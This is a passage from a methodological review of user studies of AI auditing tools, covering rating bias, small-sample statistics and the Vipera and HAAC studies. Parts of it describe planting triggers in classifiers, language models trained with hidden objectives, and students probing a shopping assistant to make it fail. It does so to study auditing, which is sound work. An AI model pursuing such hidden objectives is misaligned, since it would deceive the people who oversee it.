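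The recordings also showed that some participants looked only for evidence that supported their hypothesis, a problem that no usefulness rating would have revealed. Two who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the questions it got right. Another requested sentences that showed bias against Mormons without also trying unbiased sentences about Mormons, so a failure could have come from the hostile wording rather than the mention of Mormons. Someone who audits this way collects many failures and so has good reason to rate the tool as very useful.

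Rastogi and colleagues say that measuring the benefit of each feature needs further quantitative research. The obvious design would be to give participants the original AdaTest in one round and AdaTest++ in the other, without telling them which was newer.

### When the task decides which tool people prefer

Participants can also rate a tool favourably because the study's task suits it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photos of meals with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a set share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained some answers by showing four similar meals and others by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

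In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, which is a proxy task for what people would really do with such a system. In the second, 65 people made their own judgements about the meals after seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
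| Real task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the tasks. On the real task, people also trusted the ingredient lists more, although they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with them. Overall accuracy on the real task didn't differ significantly, so the lists were not clearly worse overall. But an auditor's job is to catch mistakes, and people gave higher ratings to the design that was worse for that. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

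The researchers suspect the difference comes from mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanation, so they prefer the explanation that takes less work. People judging a meal can skim the explanation and accept the recommendation.

Thinking aloud may have a similar effect to the proxy task. When 11 people did the real task while explaining their reasoning, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers think that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. That is plausible, but the reversal could also come from the different participants, since these 11 were mostly graduate students and the earlier ones were online workers. The result is still a reason to be cautious about ratings from think-aloud studies like Rastogi and colleagues'. Researchers who want both ratings and spoken reasoning could have participants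 work silently, rate the tool, and then do another task aloud.

This kind of bias can go either way, but it tends to favour the researchers' tool because they choose the task and naturally choose one the tool was built for.

### Does the bias cancel in a comparison?

A common reply to all this is that participants are polite about both tools, so the bias disappears when researchers subtract one rating from the other. This is partly right:

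measured difference = true difference + (bias for the new tool − bias for the baseline)

Suppose unbiased ratings would average 3.0 for the baseline and 3.5 for the new tool. If politeness adds 0.5 to both, the difference is still 0.5. Agreement bias and general friendliness towards a colleague should mostly cancel in this way. But if participants know which tool the researcher built and add 0.5 only to that one, the measured difference doubles to 1.0. The "new" label, extra training and a poorly finished baseline also affect the two tools differently, so their effects don't cancel.

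Bias can even hide a real advantage when ratings approach the top of the scale. Suppose the unbiased averages were 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5, and bias raised each rating by up to 0.5. The first average could rise to 4.5, but the second could not exceed 5.0, so the difference could shrink from 0.8 to 0.5.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) took four classic comparisons from behavioural research and deliberately pushed participants in opposite directions in the two conditions. This didn't eliminate or reverse any real effect, but in the larger online samples it sometimes produced an effect where there was none. If the same is true of tool ratings, a clear preference for a much better tool is fairly trustworthy, but a slight preference between two similar tools could come entirely from participants knowing which tool is the researcher's. Participants don't always favour the new tool. Hossain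 and colleagues' 16 participants gave the plain spreadsheet a slightly higher SUS score than ExCritique.

A between-subjects design may make the bias more equal, because participants who use only the baseline can easily assume it is the researcher's tool and rate it just as politely. But few tool studies can recruit enough participants for this design.

### Which remedies have evidence?

| Remedy | Evidence | Remaining problem |
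|---|---|---|
| Not saying who built which tool | Direct: 4 of 50 drivers chose the bad video, against 18 or 27 when an interviewer claimed it (Dell and colleagues) | Participants may guess |
| A facilitator from outside the team | Indirect: drivers' answers depended on which interviewer they met | Enthusiasm for one tool can still show |
| Neutral names for the tools | Indirect but good: the label "new" changed preferences by itself (Ma and colleagues) | One tool may look like a prototype |
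| An equally polished baseline | Plausible | Takes time to build |
| Anonymous forms | Plausible | Easy to identify people in a group of 12 |
| Asking for faults | Plausible | People may invent some |
| Forced choice between the tools | Mixed | Turns slight leanings into clear preferences |

Anonymous forms can spare participants the embarrassment of criticising a researcher's tool, but they don't remove participants' expectations about the study. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* warns that participants' beliefs can distort results even in fully automated studies, where they don't interact with a researcher.

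Asking "What were the three worst things about this tool?" makes criticism part of the task, so even polite participants can offer some. But people who see a better frame rate in an identical video can probably also find faults that aren't there. Dell and colleagues recommend asking for facts rather than opinions where possible. Researchers can check the answer to "Which chart did you stop using, and when?" against the recording.

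Forced choice avoids agreement bias and the crowding of ratings at the top of the scale. However, when two tools seem nearly equal, a slight influence is enough to decide the choice, which may be why Ma and colleagues' label had a large effect on preferences but only a modest one on ratings. Researchers should at least include a "no difference" option. Without it, the 56 people who correctly said that the two identical videos looked the same would have had to pick one.

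A placebo control, which Kosch and colleagues recommend, is a stronger method but is rare in tool studies. Participants might use two versions of an auditing tool, both described as putting likely failures first, though one shows examples in random order. Any advantage of the real version then can't come from the description. The researchers need to tell participants about the deception afterwards. Kosch and colleagues searched computing research and found 27 relevant publications, only four of which had used such a control.

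The second method is to add to the bias deliberately and measure how much the answers change. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2017), De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth told some participants that the researchers expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. If this open pressure moves the answers only a little, the subtler pressure in an ordinary study can't have moved them far. Splitting 16 participants into two such groups would reveal very little, so the method suits large online studies. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough in economics experiments. Participants in those experiments usually have money at stake in their decisions, whereas participants rating a tool lose nothing by rating it too highly.

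## What can ratings from ten or twenty people establish?

In a study with ten or twenty participants, chance error, which comes from who happened to take part, is often as large as the difference between tools that the researchers hope to measure. Recruiting more people reduces this error, but it doesn't correct for polite participants or a weak baseline.

### Why studies are small

*Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined the sample sizes of all studies published in 2014 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Among the 560 studies that gave a number, the most common sample size was 12 and the median was 18. The median was 15 for in-person studies and 77 for remote ones.

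Samples are this small largely because of money and access. A moderated session takes an hour or more of a researcher's time, and some kinds of participant are scarce (Caine's examples include surgeons and astronauts). Researchers can calculate in advance how many people they need only if they can estimate how large the tool's effect will be, and for a new tool there is usually no earlier data. Many probably go by what similar papers did, so 12 can remain normal without anyone having shown that it is enough.

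Newer participant counts come from research on explainable AI, the field closest to model auditing. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies with 3 to 680 participants, 81 of which had fewer than 100. The average was about 95, but a few large online studies can raise an average a lot. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants. Only six of them listed sample size as a limitation. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) mentions papers that relied on two or three domain experts.

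*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) summarises a survey by Peters and colleagues of 220 user studies in explainable AI. Most of the studies did not justify their sample size, and most generalised beyond the people they had tested.

Caine also criticises reviewers who reject papers because a sample "is too small" without saying what it is too small for. Each extra participant adds a little less information than the one before, and no particular sample size makes a study valid. Twelve people may be enough for one claim and far too few for another, so it helps to calculate what a given number can support.

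### How uncertain is a percentage or an average?

In the ATMSeer study, 11 of 13 participants (85%) agreed that they were confident in the model they had selected. Another 13 people would probably have produced a different percentage. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. If researchers ran many such studies and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

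The simplest textbook formula gives a range of 65% to 104% here, which can't be right. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 11 of 13, the interval runs from about 58% to 96%. We can therefore be fairly sure that most people like these participants would feel confident in their model, but the true share could be anywhere from a modest majority to nearly everyone. If 85 of 100 people had agreed, the interval would have been 77% to 91%.

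Even if all ten participants in a study agree that a tool is useful, the interval extends down to 72%, so more than a quarter of potential users might disagree.

For an average score, the calculation uses the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores differ from one another:

margin = t × standard deviation / √n

The multiplier t depends on the sample size and is 2.306 for nine people. Suppose a study collects nine SUS forms, as the pilot for PatchLens did, and the scores have a standard deviation of 15. The margin is 2.306 × 15 / 3, or about 11.5 points. An average of 68 would be compatible with a true average anywhere from 56.5 to 79.5, a range that runs from clearly worse than average to almost an A−. Reducing the margin to five points would require about 37 people.

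These intervals account only for chance. They treat the participants as a random sample of the people the researchers want to know about, but participants are almost never chosen that way. ATMSeer's participants were graduate students, so the interval of 58% to 96% doesn't apply to credit analysts at a bank.

### Are ratings numbers?

Averaging ratings assumes that the steps between answers are equal. "Agree" counts as 4 and "strongly agree" as 5, but nobody knows whether the difference between them is as large as the difference between "neutral" and "agree". Statisticians call data ordinal if the values have an order but the distances between them are unknown, and interval if the steps are equal. They have argued for decades about whether it is acceptable to analyse ratings as interval data.

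Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, cite Norman (2010) as a defender of the practice and Liddell and Kruschke (2018) as critics. Norman points to studies going back to the 1930s in which standard tests mostly gave the right answer on skewed, lumpy and ordinal data, including with small samples. He concludes that reviewers who reject such analyses on principle are worrying needlessly.

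Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ratings as numbers can produce false alarms, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups. The reversal can happen when opinions about one tool vary much more than opinions about the other. Someone who loves a tool can't give it more than 5, so the strongest enthusiasm doesn't show up in the average, while a few 1s pull it down a lot. They also argue that averaging several items doesn't fix the problem. *Ordinal Models*, a presentation on the alternatives, reports that Liddell and Kruschke looked at 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data and found that the data were treated as numbers in every one.

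Schnuerch and colleagues think this dispute distracts from a more basic problem. They illustrate the problem with invented answers from 100 new Marines and 100 new college students about how often they feel sad. In the last column of the table, the answers are treated as numbers from 1 to 5.

| Group | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 2.75 |
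| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 | 3.62 |

Thirty Marines are always sad, compared with 20 students, even though students are sadder on average and would also come out sadder in a rank-based test. Anyone who used the averages to decide where to send counsellors would overlook the group with more people in serious trouble.

An average rating can hide a split among participants. If six people give a tool 7 out of 7 and six give it 1, the average is 4, the same as if all 12 had given it 4. The tool with split ratings might be excellent for people with a certain background, while the tool that everyone rated 4 probably isn't excellent for anyone. A paper with 12 participants can easily print every rating, which would let readers see the difference.

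Norman's side seems right in practice for an SUS score. The total of ten items can take 41 values, and small inequalities between the steps are unlikely to matter much next to a margin of 11 points. The objection is stronger for a single item with five options, especially when most people choose the top two.

### Three ways to compare two tools

In a within-subjects study, researchers usually test the differences between each person's two ratings. The test produces a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tools were equal. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

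The paired t-test divides the average difference by its expected chance error:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

Suppose eight people give a new tool SUS scores that are 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5, 15, 17.5 and 20 points higher than their scores for the baseline. The average difference is 11.25, and a paired t-test gives a t of 5.2 and a p of about 0.001. Now suppose the last person rated the baseline much lower, so their difference is 60 points instead of 20. The average rises to 16.25, but t falls to 2.5 and p rises to about 0.04. One person's stronger preference for the new tool makes the evidence for it look weaker, because it increases the standard deviation proportionally more than the average.

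The Wilcoxon signed-rank test avoids this by using ranks. Researchers rank the differences by size, ignoring their direction, with 1 for the smallest, and add up the ranks of the differences that favour each tool. In both versions of the example, every difference favours the new tool, so its total is 36, the baseline's is 0, and the p-value is 0.008.

The signed-rank test, which researchers often describe as the safe choice for ordinal data, assumes that the steps on the rating scale are comparable. It ranks the differences between ratings, so it has to treat a change from 2 to 4 as larger than a change from 4 to 5. A sign test doesn't need this assumption because it only counts how many people preferred each tool, but it discards more information.

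The third option, ordinal regression, assumes that each person has an underlying opinion that can take any value, and that thresholds divide the range of opinions into the available answers, as Schnuerch and colleagues explain. Someone whose opinion lies between the third and fourth thresholds answers 4 out of 5. The model estimates the thresholds from how often people choose each answer, so the steps between answers can differ in size. It also estimates how far opinions shift from one tool to the other. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with free software.

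This is probably the best method for single items in a large study. But with 12 people and seven response options, some options will have one response or none, so the data provide little information about where the thresholds are. The estimates then depend heavily on what the researcher assumed beforehand.

For the small studies in this field, a paired t-test suits SUS scores and other totals unless a participant's difference is an extreme outlier, in which case the signed-rank test is better. The t-test also gives a confidence interval in points, which readers can interpret. For a single item, the data may support only a count of the participants who agreed and a sign test.

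### What a small sample can detect

An exact signed-rank test can't give an arbitrarily small p-value. If two tools are really equal, each person's difference is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The most extreme possible result is that all n differences go the same way. The probability of that is 1/2ⁿ for each direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

minimum p = 2 / 2ⁿ.

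With five people, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test can't reach 0.05 even if all five strongly prefer the new tool. With seven, it is 0.016. The VERA study hit that limit with ten participants because the test leaves out ties. Ties are common with single questionnaire items, so a study of 12 people may have only six or seven usable differences.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose a new tool raises ratings by half a point, and the difference between each person's two ratings has a standard deviation of one point. With 12 participants, a paired t-test would detect the improvement only about 35% of the time. The researchers would need 34 people to reach 80%, the usual target. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, power with 12 people would be about 18%, and the researchers would need about 73 people to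 reach 80%.

| Participants | Smallest signed-rank p | Margin on an average SUS score | Chance of detecting a half-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | ±18.6 | 14% |
| 7 | 0.016 | ±13.9 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.004 | ±11.5 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.0005 | ±9.5 | 35% |
| 20 | below 0.0001 | ±7.0 | 56% |
| 40 | below 0.0001 | ±4.8 | 87% |

The table assumes no ties, a standard deviation of 15 for SUS scores, and a standard deviation of one point for the differences in ratings.

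Caine calculates that a typical in-person, within-subjects study at CHI, with 17 participants, has a power of 0.49 to detect a large effect. That seems too pessimistic, because the figure fits an average difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. For a large effect, usually defined as 0.8 standard deviations, the power would be about 0.87. Studies of this size can therefore detect large effects quite reliably but miss about half of the medium ones.

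Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 12 people and a standard deviation of one point, the observed difference has to be at least 0.64 points to reach significance. If the true difference is half a point, every study that finds a significant improvement will overestimate it. When only the significant studies get published, the literature will exaggerate the improvements.

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two tools are equally good. ExCritique scored 2.8 points lower than its spreadsheet baseline on the SUS. If the differences between the 16 participants' two scores had a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 points worse to 5 points better, which is compatible with either a real disadvantage or a modest advantage.

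### Testing many items

A questionnaire with ten items offers ten chances to find a difference. If two tools are identical and the items are independent, the probability that at least one item gives a p-value below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If a study tests 20 unrelated questionnaire items at the 5% significance level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Items in a questionnaire are usually related, which lowers this chance somewhat. Schrum and colleagues cite a deliberately silly demonstration in which researchers compared star signs on more than 200 diagnoses. They found that people born under Leo were more likely to go to hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding, and those born under Sagittarius with a broken upper arm.

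The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten items, a result then needs a p-value below 0.005. This makes false alarms much rarer, but with 12 people it also cuts the chance of detecting a half-point gain from 35% to about 9%. With seven usable differences, the signed-rank test can't reach significance if even four items are tested, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.016 and the corrected threshold is 0.0125 (0.05 divided by 4).

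Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest of ten p-values by ten, the next smallest by nine, and so on. But the best solution is to run fewer tests. Researchers who choose one main outcome before the study, such as the total SUS score, need no correction for it. They can still report the other items, as long as they describe them as hints for later studies and don't single out the one that happened to look good.

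### What reviewers find in published papers

*Effective Use of Likert Scales in Visualization Evaluations* (South, Saffo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 134 evaluations of data visualisations published between 2009 and 2019. The review is closely relevant here because many auditing tools are visualisations. When a paper contained both performance measures and ratings, its analysis of the ratings was less rigorous. Papers were also inconsistent about whether they treated ratings as ordered categories or as continuous numbers, and some omitted details of how they had constructed the items, which makes the studies hard to repeat.

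Of the 110 human-robot interaction papers that Schrum and colleagues reviewed, 56% didn't confirm the assumptions behind their statistical tests, such as that the data roughly follow a bell curve. About 21% applied tests meant for interval data to single items without checking for skew or explaining why this was acceptable, and 31% reported averages and standard deviations for single items. About 11% tested several items for one hypothesis without correcting for multiple comparisons. When Schrum and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to the papers that reported p-values, an average of 40% of each paper's results were no longer significant.

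That last figure is the most worrying, though Schrum and colleagues point out that the correction is conservative and that the papers' conclusions may still be right. The figure about assumptions matters less than it seems to, because a test for a bell curve has little power with 12 people. It would often miss severe skew, so reporting such a test wouldn't make a paper much more trustworthy.

The two reviews give different advice about which test to use. Schrum and colleagues recommend rank-based tests for ratings as the safer choice, partly because, in a simulation they cite, the t-test gave more false positives than the signed-rank test for single items with 5 to 15 people. South and colleagues warn that some papers may lose power by using rank-based tests when they don't need to. Both can be right, since the first concern is mainly about single items and the second applies most clearly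 to multi-item scores. In either case, switching tests usually changes a p-value much less than adding ten participants would.

### A full example: Vipera

*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool for auditing AI systems that generate images from text. An auditor enters a prompt, such as "a cinematic photo of a doctor", and the tool produces a set of images. It then draws a scene graph, which is a tree of the things in the images. The auditor can add criteria to the tree, such as the doctor's gender. A language model labels every image by each criterion, and bar charts show the results. A language model also suggests further criteria and prompts.

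The researchers recruited 20 students and four expert auditors and made four versions of the tool. Version A had neither the scene graph nor the AI suggestions, B had only the scene graph, C had only the suggestions, and D was the full tool. Every participant used A first and D last, with half using B in between and half using C. They had 15 minutes with each version to learn as much as they could about the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. After the last round, they rated their workload with each version on the six NASA-TLX questions.

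All participants used the versions in the same order, from simplest to fullest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counterbalancing might have reduced learning effects, but they feared a contrast effect, in which someone who had already used the full tool might judge the simpler one by its missing features.

This is a reasonable concern about how people work with each version, but it doesn't justify using that order for the ratings. Participants gave all their workload ratings at the end, when everyone had used the full tool and could judge version A by its missing features. The design therefore allowed the learning effect without removing the contrast effect from the ratings. Rating each version straight after using it would have helped.

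The main result is that participants rated their own performance higher with the full tool than with version A. Huang and colleagues report t(23) = 2.685 and p = 0.0066, where 23 is the number of participants minus one. Holm's correction for six workload questions raised the p-value to 0.0397, just below the significance threshold.

But 0.0066 is a one-sided p-value, so it counts only chance differences in favour of the full tool. The two-sided value for the same t is about 0.013. Multiplying that by six gives about 0.08, which is no longer significant. The tests are described as "paired t-tests" in the paper's main text, and there is no mention there that they were one-sided.

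One-sided tests are legitimate when researchers commit to them in advance and would treat a difference in the other direction as no different from zero. The second condition is hard to argue here, because an increase in workload would be an important finding, and Huang and colleagues discuss signs that the scene graph caused one. The data lean towards the full tool whichever test is used, but the claim of a statistically significant improvement depends on the unstated choice of a one-sided test.

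Two other reported values suggest an error in the correction. The p-value for physical demand was corrected from 0.0254 to 0.0762, while the slightly larger one for mental demand was corrected from 0.0257 to only 0.0514. Under Holm's method, a larger p-value can't have a smaller corrected value. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since the paper treats neither result as significant.

A stronger result is that the 12 people who used version C rated it much less mentally demanding than version A (t(11) = −5.063, two-sided p ≈ 0.0004). The p-value stays below 0.005 when multiplied by 12 to correct for the 12 planned comparisons in that part of the analysis. Practice could explain some of the difference, because C always came second. But practice alone would presumably have made the second round feel easier for both groups, and the group that used B second gave it a slightly higher median rating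 for mental demand than A. The AI suggestions therefore probably made the work feel less demanding, although participants gave all their ratings at the end, so politeness towards the more advanced versions could have contributed.

The logs are harder to interpret. People used more criteria with the fuller versions, but the AI had written 87% of the criteria in version C and 78% in version D. They saved fewer charts and images as evidence, down from 1.2 per prompt with version A to 0.8 with the full tool. Huang and colleagues suggest that people were busy exploring. Some participants also said it was hard to find anything new in the later rounds. The fixed order would cause this with any tool. The study can't separate these explanations.

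Huang and colleagues also had participants rate the tool's components, and say that people generally found them helpful. The scene graph averaged 3.50 and the AI support 3.67. The paper describes these as seven-point items, which would make 4 neutral. If that is correct, the scene graph's average was below neutral, and so was its whole interval, which runs from about 3.1 to 3.9 with 24 people and a standard deviation of 0.885. If the items had five points, the same averages would be mildly positive. A chart of the individual answers would have shown which scale was used.

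### Finding problems takes fewer people than measuring a score

An old recommendation in usability testing is that about five participants are enough to discover usability problems. Caine found expert advice for this purpose ranging from 4 ± 1 people for think-aloud studies to 10 ± 2. This advice doesn't apply to estimating an average rating or comparing two tools.

If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

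chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A problem that affects 30% of users has an 83% chance of appearing in a study of five people. One that affects 10% has a 41% chance with five people, 72% with 12 and 88% with 20. Small studies are good at finding common problems but much less reliable for rare ones, which could be serious in an auditing tool if they cause someone to approve a faulty model. Three rounds of five people, with repairs in between, may be a better use of 15 participants than one large round.

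Seeing one participant misread a chart is enough to establish that the chart can be misread, but a small study gives only a rough estimate of how often that happens. If three of five participants misread it, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share runs from 23% to 88%. In the FINCH study, five participants were enough to show that "validate" was ambiguous, but the SUS score of 82 would have a 95% margin of error of almost 19 points if the standard deviation were 15.

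## What should be measured alongside the questionnaire?

Researchers can plant failures in a model and count how many of them participants miss, and they can use new data to check how many of the failures participants report are real. A questionnaire can't show either of these. Researchers can also record coverage, time, activity logs and later use at work. Each of these measures has weaknesses too.

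### Planting failures

Researchers can plant a failure by changing a model or its training data so that the model makes a particular mistake. They know about the mistake in advance, so they can count the failures that participants miss as well as those they find.

In an early study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photos of dogs, a model's predictions, and heat maps showing which parts of each photo had influenced the prediction. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. People firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Another model had learned to rely on backgrounds. Most people noticed that its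 heat maps didn't highlight the part of the photo they expected, but the median ratings were 2 or 3 and some people still recommended it, so noticing something wrong with the heat maps evidently didn't always lead people to reject the model.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a similar study with 200 people, some of whom were warned that a model might rely on irrelevant signals. Without the warning, no type of explanation led people to clearly reject a flawed model. With the warning, only people who used TCAV clearly rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV scores how much a model relies on concepts the user names. But among people who saw no explanations, the warning also lowered the median rating of a sound model from 4 to 3. Researchers therefore need to include sound models in the study too, or they may mistake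 general suspicion for skill. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and draws more favorable conclusions about some explanation methods.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 associations in an image classifier. For example, they taught it to label many pictures containing a fork as a cicada. Nine tools then generated images meant to reveal what triggered each mistake, and 1,000 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. On average, people were right no more than 50% of the time with any of the tools, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. An auditor would probably do worse, because auditors don't have a list of eight possible failures to choose from.

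Researchers have since done similar exercises with language models. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three of them found it. Four teams are too few to compare tools, but other researchers can now run larger studies with similar models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of that model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), and Sheshadri and colleagues trained the 56 AuditBench models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The drawback of public models is that participants may have read about them.

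### Are planted failures like natural ones?

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between a trigger and a mistake. The title of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) states that what researchers learn from such models "strongly depends on training methodology". A tool could therefore do well partly because of how researchers planted the failure.

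The best evidence of a difference comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, a model misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30.

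They then had AI agents predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents could use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. Similar tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none of the three improved the predictions. The researchers think planted behaviours stand out because they often show up inside the model as a concept that isn't in the prompt. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something already in the prompt, and the tools rarely showed that it was the cause.

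This result comes from agents rather than people, and the agents were predicting the effect of an edit rather than finding failures. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that if a tool doubles the number of planted failures people find, it will also double the number of natural ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by planting several kinds of failure, some of them subtle, and by separately checking whatever else participants report.

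### Checking what people report

Someone who reports 30 failures may well find more planted ones than someone who reports five, simply by reporting more, so researchers also have to count false findings.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Each flaw underestimated the risk for some group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added an abrupt jump in risk, for example at a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each and could see only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, though the prompt had named the three kinds of problem to look for. It missed the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals, in the other three audits.

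But it also reported other problems, averaging 17.3 per run on the sound models and 10.0 on the flawed ones. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand. Most of these described something real in the model that was too small to pass. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find. The false-finding rate was 60% or 15%, depending on whether trivial findings count as false. Researchers should decide whether to count them before anyone sees the results.

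These reports were about what the models computed, so Liu and Yang could check them by running the models again. Checking claims about the world also requires new outcomes. The AI listed 601 unexpected relationships from the sound models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. The models had probably learned a lot of noise, and the AI had described it accurately.

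When someone finds a failure in a model's answers or labels, researchers can run the performance-gap test on new examples. They can also edit the suspected cause, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and see whether the failure goes away. The edit should change only one thing, or researchers can't tell which change mattered.

Checking hundreds of reports by hand is slow, so researchers are increasingly likely to use an automatic judge, but its errors can favour one tool. For example, if the judge accepts well-written reports more readily, a tool that drafts reports will seem to find more failures. Casper and colleagues tried replacing their participants with CLIP, the image-matching software described earlier, but people did better and more consistently. Current models would probably do much better than CLIP, but researchers should still have people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts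 on each tool's reports, without knowing which tool was used.

### Coverage, time, logs and later use

A simple count of findings rewards people for reporting the same failure repeatedly. If someone submits 12 photos of stop signs partly covered by snow, they have found one failure. Researchers can group reports that share a cause and count the groups, though they need a rule for how similar two reports must be. They can also weight failures by severity, so that ten spelling mistakes don't outweigh one dangerous answer.

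Planted failures can't show how many natural ones remain. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists knowing whether an audit caught everything as one of two major challenges for audits of AI systems, along with the human time they take. Ecologists have a rough method for a similar problem, which is estimating how many animals live in an area from two separate catches:

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both.

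If one auditor finds 12 failures, another finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. If both auditors find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, their lists will overlap a lot and the audit will look nearly complete.

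The average time to find a first failure leaves out participants who never find one, so it is better to report the share of all participants who had found each planted failure after 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

Logs show what participants opened, edited and ignored, so researchers don't have to rely on participants' memory. But logs don't show the reasons for these actions. For example, someone who submits an AI-written report unchanged after two minutes may have read it carefully and agreed with it, or may have spent that time on something else.

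Tracking whether participants later use the tool at work comes closest to showing what its developers want to know, but it takes months and there is usually no comparison group. People may also keep using a poor tool because their manager requires it, or stop using a good one because the project ended. It is more informative to count how many findings led to a fix and repeat the tests to check whether the failures are gone.

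### An audit by 71 students

One of the larger recent human studies used several of these measures but planted no failures. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* introduces a system called HAAC (Human-Agent Audit Collaboration), which 71 students used to test an AI shopping assistant in February 2026. A probe was a message meant to make the assistant fail, such as a question about which supplements could replace a parent's medication.

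HAAC has three AI helpers. The Scenario Generator suggests probes, the Detector flags possible failures in the conversation, and the Report Generator drafts a report. Each student audited for 12 minutes with these helpers and 12 minutes without them. Thirty-five students started without them and 36 started with them.

| Measure | Without AI helpers | With AI helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per person | 4.0% | 14.2% |
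| Successful probes, all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies tried per person | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per person | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure targeted per person | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Probes rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with the helpers, six had a lower one, and 35 had no success in either round. Many of those 35 may have had no success because the rounds were short, with most students sending only two to five probes in each. If every probe had the average chance of success for its round, about 30 of the 71 students would still have had no success in either. The study is therefore weak evidence about whom HAAC helps, and longer rounds would have been more informative.

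Each student tried more strategies with the helpers, but the class as a whole tried every strategy and targeted every type of failure in both rounds. The helpers therefore seem most valuable when only a few people do the audit. The coverage measures count what students attempted, which may differ from what they found.

The study measured success by the students' own verdicts. A language model read each student's comments and report and extracted whether the student thought the assistant had failed. No independent person judged the conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that the helpers could have changed how students interpreted the answers. The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited, so the Report Generator wrote some of the text from which their verdicts were extracted.

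The students' severity ratings also don't match these verdicts well. With the helpers, students rated 133 probes as high or critical in severity, but only 51 probes counted as successful, so at least 82 unsuccessful probes had a severe rating. Some students may have been rating how bad the failure would have been if the probe had worked.

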